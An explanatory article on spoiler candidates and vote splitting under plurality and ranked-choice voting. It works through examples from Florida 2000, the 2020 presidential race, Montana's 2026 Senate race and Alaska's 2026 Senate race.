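# Spoiler effects in plurality and ranked-choice elections: weak spoilers, strong spoilers and the favorite-betrayal problem

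## What a spoiler is and how to test for one

A spoiler is a losing candidate whose presence in an election changes who wins. Americans mostly use the word for third-party candidates. In the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush won the presidency by beating Al Gore in Florida by 537 votes, while Ralph Nader of the Green Party received 97,488 votes there. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, think it reasonable to assume that enough of Nader's voters preferred Gore to Bush for Gore to have won if Nader had not run.

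Complaints about such outcomes are a main argument for replacing choose-one elections with ranked-choice voting. Maine has used ranked ballots since 2018, New York City adopted them for its 2021 primaries, and Alaska followed in 2022. But nineteen states had banned the method by March 2026, according to *The Story Your Ballot Doesn't Tell* (Haensch, 2026). Supporters often say that ranked-choice voting gets rid of spoilers. Whether it does depends partly on how the votes are counted and partly on what people mean by "spoiler".

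### One electorate, three counts

The following example has 100 voters and three candidates. Its numbers come from *The Spoiler Effect*, an archived page by the Center for Election Science, an American voting-reform group. They are a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | Republican | Democrat | Progressive |
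| 34 | Progressive | Democrat | Republican |
| 29 | Democrat | Progressive | Republican |

Under plurality voting, also called choose-one voting, each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. If everyone in this example picks their favorite, the Republican wins with 37 votes, although the other 63 voters all rank the Republican last. Those 63 lose because they divide their votes between the Progressive and the Democrat. This is called vote splitting, and it happens when like-minded voters support several candidates, leaving each with fewer votes than one of them would have had alone.

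Ranked-choice voting, or RCV, can mean any election with ranked ballots, but here it always means the instant-runoff count. If no candidate has a majority of first choices, the count eliminates the candidate with the fewest and passes those ballots to the next choice marked on them. This repeats until one candidate has a majority of the ballots still in the count. In the example, the Democrat is eliminated first, and all 29 of the Democrat's ballots pass to the Progressive, who beats the Republican 63 to 37. Real voters often rank only one or two candidates. When every candidate ranked on a ballot has been eliminated, the ballot leaves the count, and election officials call it exhausted.

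A head-to-head comparison counts how many voters prefer each of two candidates, ignoring all the others. The Democrat beats the Progressive 66 to 34, because the Republican's 37 supporters join the Democrat's 29. The Democrat also beats the Republican, 63 to 37. A candidate who beats every rival this way is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such contests. Some elections have none, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

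The same ballots can elect a Republican, a Progressive or a Democrat, depending on the counting method. The Democrat's loss under RCV is an example of a center squeeze, in which a broadly acceptable candidate is eliminated early because rivals on both sides have taken the first-choice votes. Haensch got a similar spread of winners from more realistic data, by fitting a curve to a 2025 Pew survey of party leanings and placing three hypothetical candidates along it. The left-wing candidate won under plurality and the right-wing candidate won under instant runoff.

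### The removal test

*The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (Brubach, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal version of the test for a spoiler. The paper covers elections with several seats, but the test works just as well for one. It involves removing a losing candidate from every ballot, moving everyone ranked below that candidate up a place, discarding any ballot that ranked nobody else, and counting again by the same rule. If somebody new wins, the removed candidate was a spoiler.

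In the example with 100 voters, the Republican won under plurality, so the test applies to the two losers, the Progressive and the Democrat. Without the Progressive, the Democrat gains 34 votes and wins 63 to 37. Without the Democrat, the Progressive wins by the same score. Each is therefore a spoiler for the other. Miller (2023), in *Ranked-choice voting and the spoiler effect*, calls this a case of mutual spoilers.

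Under RCV the Progressive won. Removing the Democrat doesn't change the result, because the Democrat was eliminated first. Removing the Republican leaves a two-way race that the Democrat wins 66 to 34, so the Republican is the spoiler under RCV, despite having the most first choices. Under a rule that elects the Condorcet winner, removing either loser would not change the result.

Miller proves that in a three-candidate race without ties, under both plurality and RCV, there is a spoiler exactly when the winner is not a Condorcet winner (a candidate who beats every rival head-to-head). Removing one of the three candidates turns either rule into a head-to-head contest between the other two. A winner who beats both rivals therefore still wins whichever rival is removed. If one rival would beat the winner head-to-head, removing the other rival changes the result, so that other rival is a spoiler.

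With more candidates, the test has two versions. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) allows any group of losers to be removed at once. By that standard, every RCV election in which a Condorcet winner loses has a spoiler effect, because removing everyone except that candidate and the actual winner changes the result. The definition used here removes one loser at a time, so it may miss some elections that the group version catches.

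### What the test holds fixed

The recount assumes that removing a candidate would not have changed who voted, what they thought of the remaining candidates, or how those candidates campaigned. Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 shows how much this assumption can matter. Two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, lost to a Democrat, Mary Peltola, in an RCV count. With Palin struck from the ballots, Begich beats Peltola by 87,888 to 79,458. McCune and Graham-Squire, who give these figures in an article for the website ProMarket, say the result assumes that everyone still turns out except the 21,237 people who ranked only Palin.

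That is a strong assumption about Palin's other supporters. Begich wins the recount by 8,430 votes, and that margin depends on 34,078 ballots that ranked Palin first and Begich next. If a quarter of those voters had stayed home because Palin wasn't running, Peltola would still have won. The ballots don't show how many would have stayed home.

The campaign would also have been different. *From Peltola to Begich, Ranked Choice Voting Delivered What Alaskans Wanted* (Vanderklipp, 2026) describes the two Republicans trading insults all summer while Peltola stayed on friendly terms with both. In a two-person race, Begich would presumably have attacked Peltola instead, and she would have responded. It is hard to say whom that would have helped.

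When analysts take ballots cast under one rule and count them under another, they also assume that behavior would stay the same. Brubach and colleagues warn that voters, candidates and parties might all behave differently under a different rule. Choose-one ballots pose a more basic difficulty because they record no second choices, so anyone running the test has to get those from polls or guess. A positive result therefore describes a set of preferences, and is only decent evidence of what would have happened had the candidate not run.

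### Weak and strong spoilers

Nader in Florida and the Republican in the 100-voter example both pass the removal test, but they are different kinds of spoiler. A weak spoiler has little first-choice support and no realistic path to winning, while a strong spoiler has first-choice support comparable to the leaders'. Nader was a weak spoiler, with under 2 percent of the Florida vote. Palin was a strong one in Alaska, where 31 percent of voters put her first, against 40 percent for Peltola.

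These are working labels with no settled equivalent in the research literature. The closest may be a distinction in *A voting theory primer for rationalists*, an online introduction, between a minor candidate who makes a similar major one lose and a center squeeze. Researchers measure a candidate's weakness in different ways. Miller considers two signs of it, having the fewest first choices and losing every head-to-head comparison. In *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) use four definitions of the weakest candidate, including the one with the most last-place votes and the one whose election would give voters the least total satisfaction.

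The choice of measure matters because different measures can give opposite results. The Republican in the example is strong by first choices, with the most of the three candidates, but weak by other measures, losing both head-to-head comparisons and being the last choice of 63 voters. First-choice support is the better basis for the labels used here because it determines whom an RCV count eliminates and voters can see it in polls beforehand. There is no exact percentage that separates weak from strong.

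### Who counts as a spoiler

The Center for Election Science's current page, *The Spoiler Effect*, defines a spoiler as any non-winning candidate whose presence on the ballot affects who wins. Most researchers use a similar definition. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, acknowledge that the term has several definitions and choose the removal test as one of the more common. They also give a reason to care about spoilers of any size. When Alaska's voters are offered only Begich and Peltola, they choose Begich. When Palin is also available, they reject her but switch to Peltola. It is odd for a rejected option to have that effect, even one with a following as large as Palin's.

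FairVote, a national organization that campaigns for RCV, defines spoilers more narrowly. In the FairVote article *Defining the spoiler effect*, Hutchinson uses the term only for cases where a majority bloc splits its votes among several candidates and so lets the minority bloc win. That definition doesn't require a spoiler to be a minor candidate, although Hutchinson's familiar opening examples (Ross Perot, Jill Stein and Gary Johnson) all are. Some other supporters of RCV do define spoilers as weak candidates. *Spoiler resistance analysis*, an unsigned web page, requires the spoiler to be the weaker contender and concludes that RCV has no spoiler effect.

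The test case is Kurt Wright, the Republican in Burlington's 2009 race, who led on first choices but lost the final round to the Progressive, Bob Kiss. Andy Montroll, the Democrat eliminated just before the final round, would have beaten either of them head-to-head. Bristow-Johnson (2023), in *The Performance of Ranked Choice Voting in Burlington, Vermont*, told Vermont legislators that Wright was the spoiler. Hutchinson disagrees, arguing that who wins always depends on who runs, and that RCV picked the candidate with the strongest mix of first-choice and backup support.

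Both sides accept the count, which makes Montroll the Condorcet winner. *Response to Faulty Analysis of Burlington IRV Election* (Bouricius 2009), which FairVote published in defense of the result, calls the calculation valid, "though little regarded in American politics". Bouricius objects to always electing the Condorcet winner, because that rule can elect somebody with hardly any first choices, and worries that candidates would then campaign mainly to avoid offending anyone.

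The two camps have different majorities in mind. In the 100-voter version, FairVote's majority is the 63 who put the Republican last. Plurality splits them and RCV reunites them behind the Progressive, so FairVote considers RCV to have worked. The Center's majority is the 66 who prefer the Democrat to the Progressive. RCV leaves them divided between the Democrat and the Republican, and the Progressive, the favorite of the other 34, wins. FairVote's usage is natural here if a bloc has to be like-minded, because Democrats and Republicans in Burlington had little in common beyond preferring the Democrat to the Progressive.

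Hutchinson goes too far in arguing more broadly that the critics' complaint would apply to any electoral system. Hutchinson traces the complaint to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition in Kenneth Arrow's theorem on the limits of ranked ballots. No reasonable ranked method avoids every such case, but a rule that elected the Democrat in the example would have had no spoiler on those ballots. Holliday and Pacuit offer a useful middle position. They agree with FairVote that some effects of a loser's presence are unavoidable and even proper when majority preferences form a cycle. They object only when a newcomer causes the defeat of a candidate whom most voters prefer to that newcomer. The Burlington example still fails this test, since most voters prefer the Democrat to the Republican.

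There is also a factual disagreement about Alaska. Graham-Squire and McCune say Begich and Palin split the Republican vote. Hutchinson says they did not, and points to the many Begich supporters who ranked Peltola second. But those second choices would matter if Begich had left the race. If Palin had left, her supporters would have decided it, and of those 58,974 voters, 34,078 ranked Begich next and only 3,659 ranked Peltola next. FairVote's position is much weaker on Alaska than on Burlington.

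Much of the public dispute is about the definition of "spoiler." The two sides agree on the numbers but disagree about whether Wright was a spoiler and whether RCV "eliminates spoilers." They also disagree on substance, about whether Montroll should have won and what RCV requires of voters. Vanderklipp assures voters that they can back a favorite without spoiling the race for their second choice. Whether that is true depends on whether voters ever have reason for favorite betrayal, not on how "spoiler" is defined. Favorite betrayal means ranking or choosing another candidate above one's true favorite to get a better result (Graham-Squire and McCune call it compromise voting). A voting method passes the test in *Geometric construction of voting methods that protect voters' first choices* (2010) if favorite betrayal is never the only way for a voter to get a winner they like better.

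## Testing a choose-one election for vote splitting

Choose-one voting often gives supporters of a minor candidate a reason for favorite betrayal. Suppose two major candidates, M1 and M2, get 49 and 48 percent of the vote, and a minor candidate, m, gets 3 percent, so M1 wins. If everyone who voted for m prefers M2 to M1, M2 would win 51 to 49 without m on the ballot, so m is a spoiler. Those voters could also have elected M2 by voting for M2 instead of m.

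The result depends on how many of m's voters prefer M2 and how many would still vote if m weren't running. If 60 percent of them prefer M2 and 40 percent prefer M1, removing m adds 1.8 points to M2 and 1.2 to M1, who still wins, 50.2 to 49.8. M1 also wins if all of m's voters prefer M2 but 70 percent of them would stay home rather than vote for a second choice.

### The condition for a flip

Let the winner have w votes, the challenger c and the suspected spoiler s. If the suspect had not run, a share p of the suspect's voters would have moved to the challenger and a share q to the winner, and the rest would have stayed home. The challenger would then have c + ps votes and the winner w + qs. The challenger overtakes the winner only if

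s × (p − q) > w − c

The difference p − q is the net lean of the suspect's voters toward the challenger. The net lean needed to flip the result is the winning margin divided by the suspect's votes, or one-third in the example above.

Both p and q are shares of all the suspect's voters, including those who would stay home. Surveys often report second choices only among people who would still vote, which overstates the net lean. If half of the suspect's voters would stay home, the net lean is half the survey figure.

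Because the net lean can't exceed 100 percent, a candidate with fewer votes than the winning margin can't be a spoiler. This rules out many minor candidates as spoilers without polling. In Montana's 2024 Senate race, the Republican Tim Sheehy beat the Democrat Jon Tester by 43,377 votes, according to the State of Montana's *General Election* (2024) results. The Libertarian and Green candidates together received 11,275 votes, so neither changed the winner.

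When a candidate has more votes than the margin, whether their presence changed the winner depends on p and q. Researchers estimate p and q by asking voters or by looking at how the same people voted in other contests.

### Florida in 2000

Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, and Nader received 97,488 votes there. A net lean toward Gore of about 0.55 percent among Nader's voters would have flipped the result. If all of them had still voted, choosing either Bush or Gore, Gore would have needed about 50.3 percent of them.

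Surveys reached too few Nader voters to give a precise estimate. The national exit poll covered 13,225 people, but only 264 Nader voters gave a usable second choice. Herron and Lewis (2006), in *Did Ralph Nader Spoil a Gore Presidency?*, instead used electronic records of nearly three million punch-card ballots from ten Florida counties, including about 48,000 votes for Nader. Each record showed one anonymous voter's choices in every contest, from president down to local offices.

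Herron and Lewis used the other contests to place groups of voters on a scale from Democratic to Republican. They then divided Nader's voters between Gore and Bush in the same proportions as other voters at the same point on the scale. They estimated that 61 percent of Nader's voters would have chosen Gore and 39 percent Bush if they had voted for one of the two. As a check, they dropped the scale and matched Nader's voters with people in the same county who had supported the same number of Democrats and Republicans in three statewide races. That also gave 61 percent for Gore. Matching people on their exact choices in a longer list of races gave 57.5 percent.

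A 61 to 39 split is a net lean of 22 percentage points, which would have gained Gore about 21,400 votes statewide, 40 times Bush's margin. Even the 57.5 percent estimate implies a gain of about 14,600.

The ten counties were more Democratic than the country as a whole, so Herron and Lewis treat 60 percent as an upper limit. But their conclusion would hold even if the estimate were considerably off. Without Nader in the race, Gore would have gained more than 10,000 votes in those ten counties alone. To offset that, Nader's voters in the rest of Florida would have had to prefer Bush by about 60 to 40. Even among election-day voters in Highlands, the least favorable of the ten counties for Gore, the estimate was 51 percent for Gore.

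Allowing for abstention doesn't make Bush the winner either. A third of the Nader voters in the exit poll said they would have stayed home without Nader. Herron and Lewis doubt this, because Nader's voters took part in the other contests about as often as everyone else. That is fairly weak evidence, since people who came to vote for Nader may have filled in the rest of the ballot once they were there. The A-Mark Foundation's *What Was Ralph Nader’s Potential Impact on the 2000 U.S. Presidential Election?* (2014) describes a study by Neal Allen and Brian Brox, who concluded that most third-party voters nationwide would have backed neither Gore nor Bush. But if those still voting had split 61 to 39 for Gore, Bush would have won only if more than 97 percent of Nader's Florida voters had stayed home.

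Nader therefore passes the test easily. Herron and Lewis agree that Nader was a spoiler, but dispute the idea that his voters were mostly defecting Democrats. The published version of their study, *Did Ralph Nader Spoil Al Gore's Presidential Bid?* (2007), repeats the point and attributes the outcome to how close Florida was. If the margin had been above about 21,000 votes, Nader would not have changed the result. Herron and Lewis also estimate that the confusing "butterfly" ballot in Palm Beach County reduced Gore's vote relative to Bush's by at least 2,176, which was also more than enough to change the result.

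### The Libertarian vote in 2020

Cervas and Grofman show in *Why Donald Trump Should Be a Fervent Advocate of Using Ranked-Choice Voting* that minor parties did not mainly hurt Democrats in the 2020 presidential election, contrary to a belief encouraged by memories of Nader. The Libertarian, Jo Jorgensen, received 1,865,724 votes, more than four times as many as the Green candidate, Howie Hawkins. Cervas and Grofman assume that Jorgensen's voters had the same second choices as Libertarian voters in 2016. Christopher Devine and Kyle Kopko estimate from surveys that, among the 2016 Libertarian voters who would still have voted without their candidate in the race, 60 percent preferred Donald Trump and 32 percent preferred Hillary Clinton.

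That is a net lean of 28 percent toward the Republican, so Jorgensen's candidacy probably helped Joe Biden. In the table below, the margins and Jorgensen's votes come from Cervas and Grofman, and the other columns show the results of applying the flip condition to them.

| State | Biden's margin | Jorgensen's votes | Net lean needed | Trump's net gain if all still vote | Trump's net gain if half stay home |
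|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 10,457 | 51,465 | 20% | 14,410 | 7,205 |
| Georgia | 11,779 | 62,229 | 19% | 17,424 | 8,712 |
| Wisconsin | 20,682 | 38,491 | 54% | 10,777 | 5,389 |
| Pennsylvania | 80,555 | 79,380 | over 100% | 22,226 | 11,113 |

Trump would have lost even without Jorgensen in the race. If all her voters had still voted, he would have gained Arizona and Georgia. Their 27 electoral votes would have raised his total to 259, 11 short of a majority.

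Whether Jorgensen changed the winner in those two states depends on how many of her voters would have stayed home without her, which people often ignore when they call someone a spoiler. Devine and Kopko estimated that about half of minor-party voters in 2016 would have stayed home without their candidate. At that rate, no state flips. Arizona flips only if fewer than about 27 percent of her voters stay home, and Georgia only if fewer than about 32 percent do. Cervas and Grofman write in their abstract that Jorgensen "probably cost Donald Trump victory" in both states, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. It is more reasonable to assume that all her voters would vote when asking their main question, what would have happened under RCV, because Jorgensen would still have been on the ballot.

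The 2016 percentages may not fit 2020 very well either. The Libertarian vote fell from 4.5 million to under 1.9 million between the two elections. Those who still voted Libertarian may have been more committed to the party and less willing to vote for anyone else.

### Losers' votes and party labels

Another common mistake is to conclude that somebody spoiled the election because the losers' combined votes exceed the winner's. That total includes people whose second choice was the winner. Grimes (2024), in *Spoiler Alert! Majority Winners Are No Guarantee*, treats Oregon's 2010 election for governor as one where minor candidates helped the Democrat, John Kitzhaber. Kitzhaber won by about 22,000 votes, while the Constitution Party's candidate had 20,475 and the Libertarian had 19,048, so neither could have been a spoiler alone. Removing both would have changed the result only if their voters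 had a net lean of about 56 percent toward the Republican, twice the estimate for Libertarian voters in 2016.

Grimes also describes Oregon's 2022 race for governor, in which the Democrat, Tina Kotek, won by about 67,000 votes and Betsy Johnson, an unaffiliated candidate, received 168,000. Grimes calls that more than enough to swing the election, but this is true only if Johnson's voters preferred the Republican, Christine Drazan, to Kotek by at least about 40 percentage points. Before the election, Democrats had worried that Johnson was taking votes from Kotek. If they were right, Kotek would have won by more without Johnson in the race.

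Party labels are an unreliable guide to voters' second choices. Nader ran well to the left of Gore, but 27 percent of Nader's voters in the ten Florida counties chose the Republican for the US Senate, compared with 47 percent who chose the Democrat. In three statewide races between the major parties, 18 percent of these voters chose all three Democrats and 15 percent chose all three Republicans. Green voters' second choices also vary between elections. Devine and Kopko estimated that 75 to 80 percent of Jill Stein's 2016 voters preferred Clinton to Trump, while Herron and Lewis found that 61 percent of Nader's voters favored Gore.

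Herron and Lewis seem to rely on a label in discussing James Harris of the Socialist Workers Party, who received 562 votes in Florida. They write that Harris took enough votes from Gore to change the outcome. Bush won by 537 votes, so a net 96 percent of Harris's voters would have had to prefer Gore to Bush. In Herron and Lewis's ballot records, only 26 percent of Harris's voters chose the Democrat for the Senate, while 10 percent chose the Republican and 39 percent cast no valid vote in that race. A Senate vote isn't a second choice for president, but these figures make it very unlikely that Harris was a spoiler.

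### Montana's 2026 Senate race

In Montana's 2026 Senate race, two serious candidates competed for many of the same voters. The Republican senator, Steve Daines, announced in March, just before the filing deadline, that he would not run again, and endorsed Kurt Alme (Associated Press, *Republican Kurt Alme wins election to U.S. Senate from Montana*, 2026). Seth Bodnar, a former president of the University of Montana, ran as an independent with Tester's backing. Alani Bankhead, an Air Force officer, won the Democratic nomination, and Kyle Austin ran as a Libertarian.

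Many Democrats saw the problem well before the election, but they disagreed about who should leave. One June poll had Bankhead ahead of Bodnar by 25 percent to 20, but by early August another had Bodnar ahead by 30 to 15. *Another possible shakeup in the Montana U.S. Senate race?* (Klepps, 2026) reported calls for one of them to withdraw before the August 10 deadline, but both stayed in. In September, *Republican exploits divided field in Montana Senate race* (Everett, 2026) reported that Alme was far ahead because they had failed to unite the opposition.

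Alme won with 235,693 votes, or 48.15 percent. Bodnar had 184,574 (37.71 percent), Bankhead 59,984 (12.25 percent) and Austin 9,018 (1.84 percent).

Some Democrats blamed Bodnar for the loss. *Bodnar’s independent bid leaves Montana Democrats divided about the future* (Lutey, 2026) quotes the party's state director, Emily Marburger, as saying that Bodnar "should have run as a Democrat". The removal test gives little support to the claim that Bodnar caused the loss. Without Bodnar in the race, Bankhead would still have had to make up 175,709 votes, which would require a net lean toward Bankhead of 95 percent among Bodnar's voters.

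Marburger's claim is about a different election, one with Bodnar as the Democratic nominee. American Pulse Research polled a similar matchup in February, when Daines was still running. Bodnar trailed Daines by 51 to 42 percent as an independent and by 54 to 40 percent as a Democrat. The difference is small for a poll of 607 people, but it gives no sign that running as a Democrat would have helped him.

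Bankhead is the more plausible spoiler. Bodnar lost to Alme by 51,119 votes, more than 85 percent of Bankhead's total, so removing Bankhead would have changed the result only if Bankhead's voters had favored Bodnar over Alme by more than that margin. If all of them had still voted, Bodnar would have needed about 93 percent of them. If 15 percent had stayed home, Alme would have won even if all the others had voted for Bodnar.

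Some summer polls give a rough idea of second choices because they asked the same people about the full race and about one with fewer candidates. The table compares the net lean implied by each poll with the net lean needed to change November's result.

| Poll | Candidates removed | Net lean toward Bodnar | Net lean needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart Research, June | Bankhead | 91% | 85% |
| Tavern Research, July | Bankhead | 83% | 85% |
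| GQR, July | Bankhead | 82% | 85% |
| Hart Research, August | Bankhead and Austin | 71% | 74% |

Some of the estimates are above what Bodnar needed and some are below, and they are too rough to settle the matter. All four polls came from Democratic firms. Tavern's poll included only about 120 Bankhead supporters, and rounding a candidate's support up or down by one point can move the net lean by several points.

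Bankhead's supporters had also changed by November. In June and July, most polls put Bankhead above 20 percent, roughly twice the final share. Those who left for Bodnar were presumably the ones who most wanted to beat Alme. Those who stayed may have been less willing to vote for Bodnar, which makes it somewhat more likely that Alme would have won even without Bankhead in the race. We can't be sure without knowing the second choices of the people who actually voted for Bankhead.

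Adding up the losers' votes doesn't show whether vote splitting changed the result. Bodnar and Bankhead together had 8,865 more votes than Alme, but Austin had 9,018. If every Bankhead voter had gone to Bodnar and every Austin voter to Alme, Alme would have won by 153 votes. Vanderklipp (2026), in *Three Ways to Treat Montana's Vote Splitting Problem*, complains that most voters cast ballots against the winner but acknowledges that it isn't clear whether Alme had majority support.

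### Backing a spoiler on purpose

A party that can't win over its opponent's supporters may still gain by steering them to a minor candidate. Each voter who switches takes one vote from the opponent without adding any to the party's own total. For example, it may be easier to persuade a left-wing voter to choose a Green than a Republican.

Vanderklipp writes that Democratic and Republican activists in Montana repeatedly support minor candidates who might take votes from the other side and work against those who might take votes from their own. The state's close elections make this tempting. For example, Tester first won a Senate seat in 2006 by 3,562 votes, when 10,377 people voted for neither major-party candidate.

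Outside groups also tried to influence the 2026 Democratic primary. More Jobs, Less Government, a political committee that had worked to elect Sheehy in 2024, paid for advertisements that attacked Reilly Neill, one of Bankhead's rivals, as a liberal and claimed that Bankhead would work with Trump. The committee reported the advertisements as support for Bankhead. But Progressive Vet PAC, which spent $592,000 on mailings for Bankhead, said the advertisements were really meant to help Neill. That is plausible, since many Democratic primary voters would like a liberal and dislike someone who works with Trump.

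Brian Miller, a US House candidate, was suspicious of Progressive Vet too, suggesting that it wanted Bankhead to win the primary and then withdraw in Bodnar's favor. Neill had publicly ruled out withdrawing, and Bankhead, when asked about it, said "not only no, but hell no". Jeremy Johnson, a political scientist at Carroll College in Montana, thought Republicans would probably prefer to face both a Democrat and an independent. None of this proves what the committees intended, or that their spending changed the result.

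Starting in mid-July, a committee supporting Bodnar instead tried to push out a possible spoiler, Bankhead, and paid for signs and online advertisements suggesting that Bankhead should leave the race.

Backing a minor candidate can be an inefficient way to hurt an opponent. If half of Libertarian voters would stay home without a Libertarian candidate, and the rest would split 60% to 32% between Republicans and Democrats, every 100 Libertarian votes reduce the Republican's margin over the Democrat by 14 votes. Anyone promoting a Libertarian to hurt a Republican would need to find voters who lean much more Republican than that. The tactic also depends on the voting rule, and Vanderklipp would like Montana to weaken it by adopting top-two primaries or fusion voting, which lets several parties nominate the same candidate.

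## Why ranked-choice voting neutralizes most minor spoilers

In the earlier race with M1 on 49 percent, M2 on 48 and the minor candidate m on 3, an RCV count eliminates m first. If all of m's voters rank M2 second, M2 wins 51 to 49, the same result as without m on the ballot, so m is not a spoiler. An m supporter helps M2 as much by ranking M2 second as by ranking M2 first.

### Why the first candidate eliminated is never a spoiler

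This works in any RCV election for the candidate with the fewest first choices, whom we call x. We can compare a count that includes x with one that starts with x already removed from every ballot.

1. In the count with x, the first round eliminates x. Ballots that ranked x first pass to their next choice, or leave the count if they have none. All the other ballots stay where they are.
2. In the count without x, each ballot starts with whichever remaining candidate it ranks highest. That is the same candidate it supports after the first round of the other count.
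3. From then on the two counts have the same candidates and the same votes, so they eliminate the same people in the same order and elect the same winner.

If a candidate has a majority of first choices, the count stops before eliminating x. Removing x from the ballots can't take votes from that candidate or add ballots to the count, so the majority winner still wins. If candidates tie for last place, the argument also requires the counts with and without x to break ties in the same way.

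The argument also applies to several minor candidates at once. Suppose a group of them has fewer first choices combined than any single candidate outside the group. Even if all the group's votes end up with one member, that member still trails everyone else, so the count eliminates the whole group first. The remaining candidates then have the same vote totals they would have had if one member of the group had never run, so no member can be a spoiler.

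This gives a quick check that doesn't require knowing voters' second choices. In Montana's 2026 Senate race, Bankhead and Austin together had 69,002 votes and Bodnar had 184,574. If those had been first choices in an RCV election, neither Bankhead nor Austin could have been a spoiler.

Under ranked-choice voting, Nader could not have spoiled the 2000 election in Florida by causing Gore to be eliminated before the final round, because all the minor candidates combined had far fewer votes than Gore. Gore would still have needed some second choices from Nader's voters, but not many. Even if only 3 percent of Nader's voters had ranked either Gore or Bush, Gore would have won if those voters had split 61 to 39 in his favor.

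### Near-identical candidates

RCV also gives some protection against vote splitting between similar candidates who are not minor. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) introduces the problem with an election in which Tideman, aged 12, ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, to divide her support, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte in the race, and RCV would have given the same result with Charlotte in it.

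Tideman calls a group of two or more candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them or tied with any of them. The group must leave out at least one candidate. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether an outsider wins or which outsider wins.

RCV passes this test, apart from complications with ties, while plurality fails it, as the class election shows. When a clone is eliminated, that candidate's ballots go to another clone if one remains, so the last clone left has the same votes no matter how many started. If three clones have 20, 19 and 16 percent of first choices against an opponent's 45, the last of them wins with 55 percent, assuming voters rank all three.

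The criterion still allows one clone to affect which of the others wins. Suppose all 100 voters in the Burlington example also ranked a fourth candidate last. The Republican, the Progressive and the Democrat would then be clones, because nobody ranks the fourth candidate between them. But the Democrat would still lose because the Republican ran.

Few ranked methods are independent of clones. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer prove that among rules that score the candidates and repeatedly eliminate the one with the lowest score, only the kind of count used in RCV has a similar property. According to *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024), the other standard clone-independent methods all elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, but they are much more complicated, which makes them harder to "sell" to voters and politicians. Tideman, who proposed one of these methods,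 considered it a serious shortcoming that RCV does not always elect a Condorcet winner.

Exact clones are very rare in large elections because a few voters almost always rank someone between two similar candidates. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) found none in 1,070 Scottish local elections, even though parties often ran several candidates in the same contest. It is therefore more useful to ask whether RCV still protects candidates who are nearly clones.

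With three candidates, ranked-choice voting partly prevents two similar candidates from spoiling the election for each other. Delemazure proves that if at most a third of voters rank the third candidate between the two similar ones, at least one of the two can drop out without changing whether the pair or the third candidate wins. Under that condition, the two can't both lose when either would have won without the other in the race, as happened to the Democrat and the Progressive under plurality in the Burlington example. But one of them may still make the other lose.

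With four or more candidates, even a very small number of voters who separate the pair can change the result. One of Delemazure's examples has 45 voters, 41 of whom rank candidates a and b next to each other. Candidate a wins the RCV count, but a and b each help to keep a third candidate, d, out of the final round, and if either drops out, d beats the other 23 to 22. With more voters in the same pattern, the share separating a from b can be arbitrarily small. But the example depends on very close margins, and in Delemazure's real-world data, removing one of two candidates was less likely to change the outcome the closer they were to being clones.

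### Two Dan Sullivans in Alaska

Alaska's 2026 Senate race had two candidates named Dan Sullivan. One was the Republican senator, Dan S. Sullivan, and the other was Daniel J. Sullivan, a 69-year-old retired teacher. The senator's main opponent was Mary Peltola, the Democrat who won Alaska's 2022 special House election.

Alaska holds a single primary for all parties and sends the top four candidates to a ranked-choice general election. The teacher qualified with 3,610 votes, or 2.46 percent, according to the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Summary Report* (2026), a nearly complete unofficial count.

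Republicans worried that the teacher would take votes meant for the senator. In late October, the *New York Times* reported that people tied to Peltola's campaign had helped recruit the teacher. The report relied partly on a former campaign manager who later tried to retract her statements (Hanson, 2026, *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*). Peltola and the Democrats' Senate campaign committee denied the allegation. Federal and state investigations were still open in late November, and nobody had been charged.

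Critics called this ballot stacking, or recruiting extra candidates to manipulate a race, and used it to argue against Alaska's whole election system. Defenders replied that the trick wouldn't work with ranked ballots. Bailey (2026), in *You Can't Blame Alaska's 'Decoy Dan' On Ranked Choice Voting*, pointed out that the ballot labeled the senator as the Republican incumbent, and that anyone still unsure could rank both Sullivans. Bailey also gave examples of the same trick in choose-one elections, including a 2020 Florida race in which a recruited candidate who shared a Democratic incumbent's last name helped flip a district by 32 votes.

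The defenders are right about how the count works, but their argument assumes that confused voters would rank both men. Someone who mistook the teacher for the senator might think they had already voted for the senator and see no reason to rank the other Sullivan.

Peltola won a majority of first choices, so second choices did not decide the race, though for a while it looked as though they might. *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) reported that the November 13 count had Peltola at 49.84 percent of first choices and Senator Sullivan at 46.09 percent. Later ballots took Peltola past 50 percent. Hanson gives the certified result as 144,583 votes (50.1 percent) for Peltola and 132,022 (45.8 percent) for the senator. The teacher received 4,767. Other reports give slightly different totals.

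Peltola's first-round majority meant that there were no transfers. The state publishes anonymous records of the rankings, however, and FairVote used them to work out what transfers would have done. Hutchinson (2026), in *Did the “second Dan Sullivan” affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?*, gives these figures for the two minor candidates, the teacher and a Republican named Gerald Heikes:

| First choice | First-choice votes | To Peltola | To Senator Sullivan | To neither |
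|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel J. Sullivan | 4,829 | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| Gerald Heikes | 6,229 | 18% | 41% | 41% |

Peltola would have won the final round by about 11,600 votes, 52.1 percent to 47.9. The two Sullivans were not clones, because about a third of the teacher's voters ranked Peltola ahead of the senator. Among those voters, 73 percent also ranked the Democrat first for governor. Hutchinson suggests many were Democratic-leaning voters casting a protest vote.

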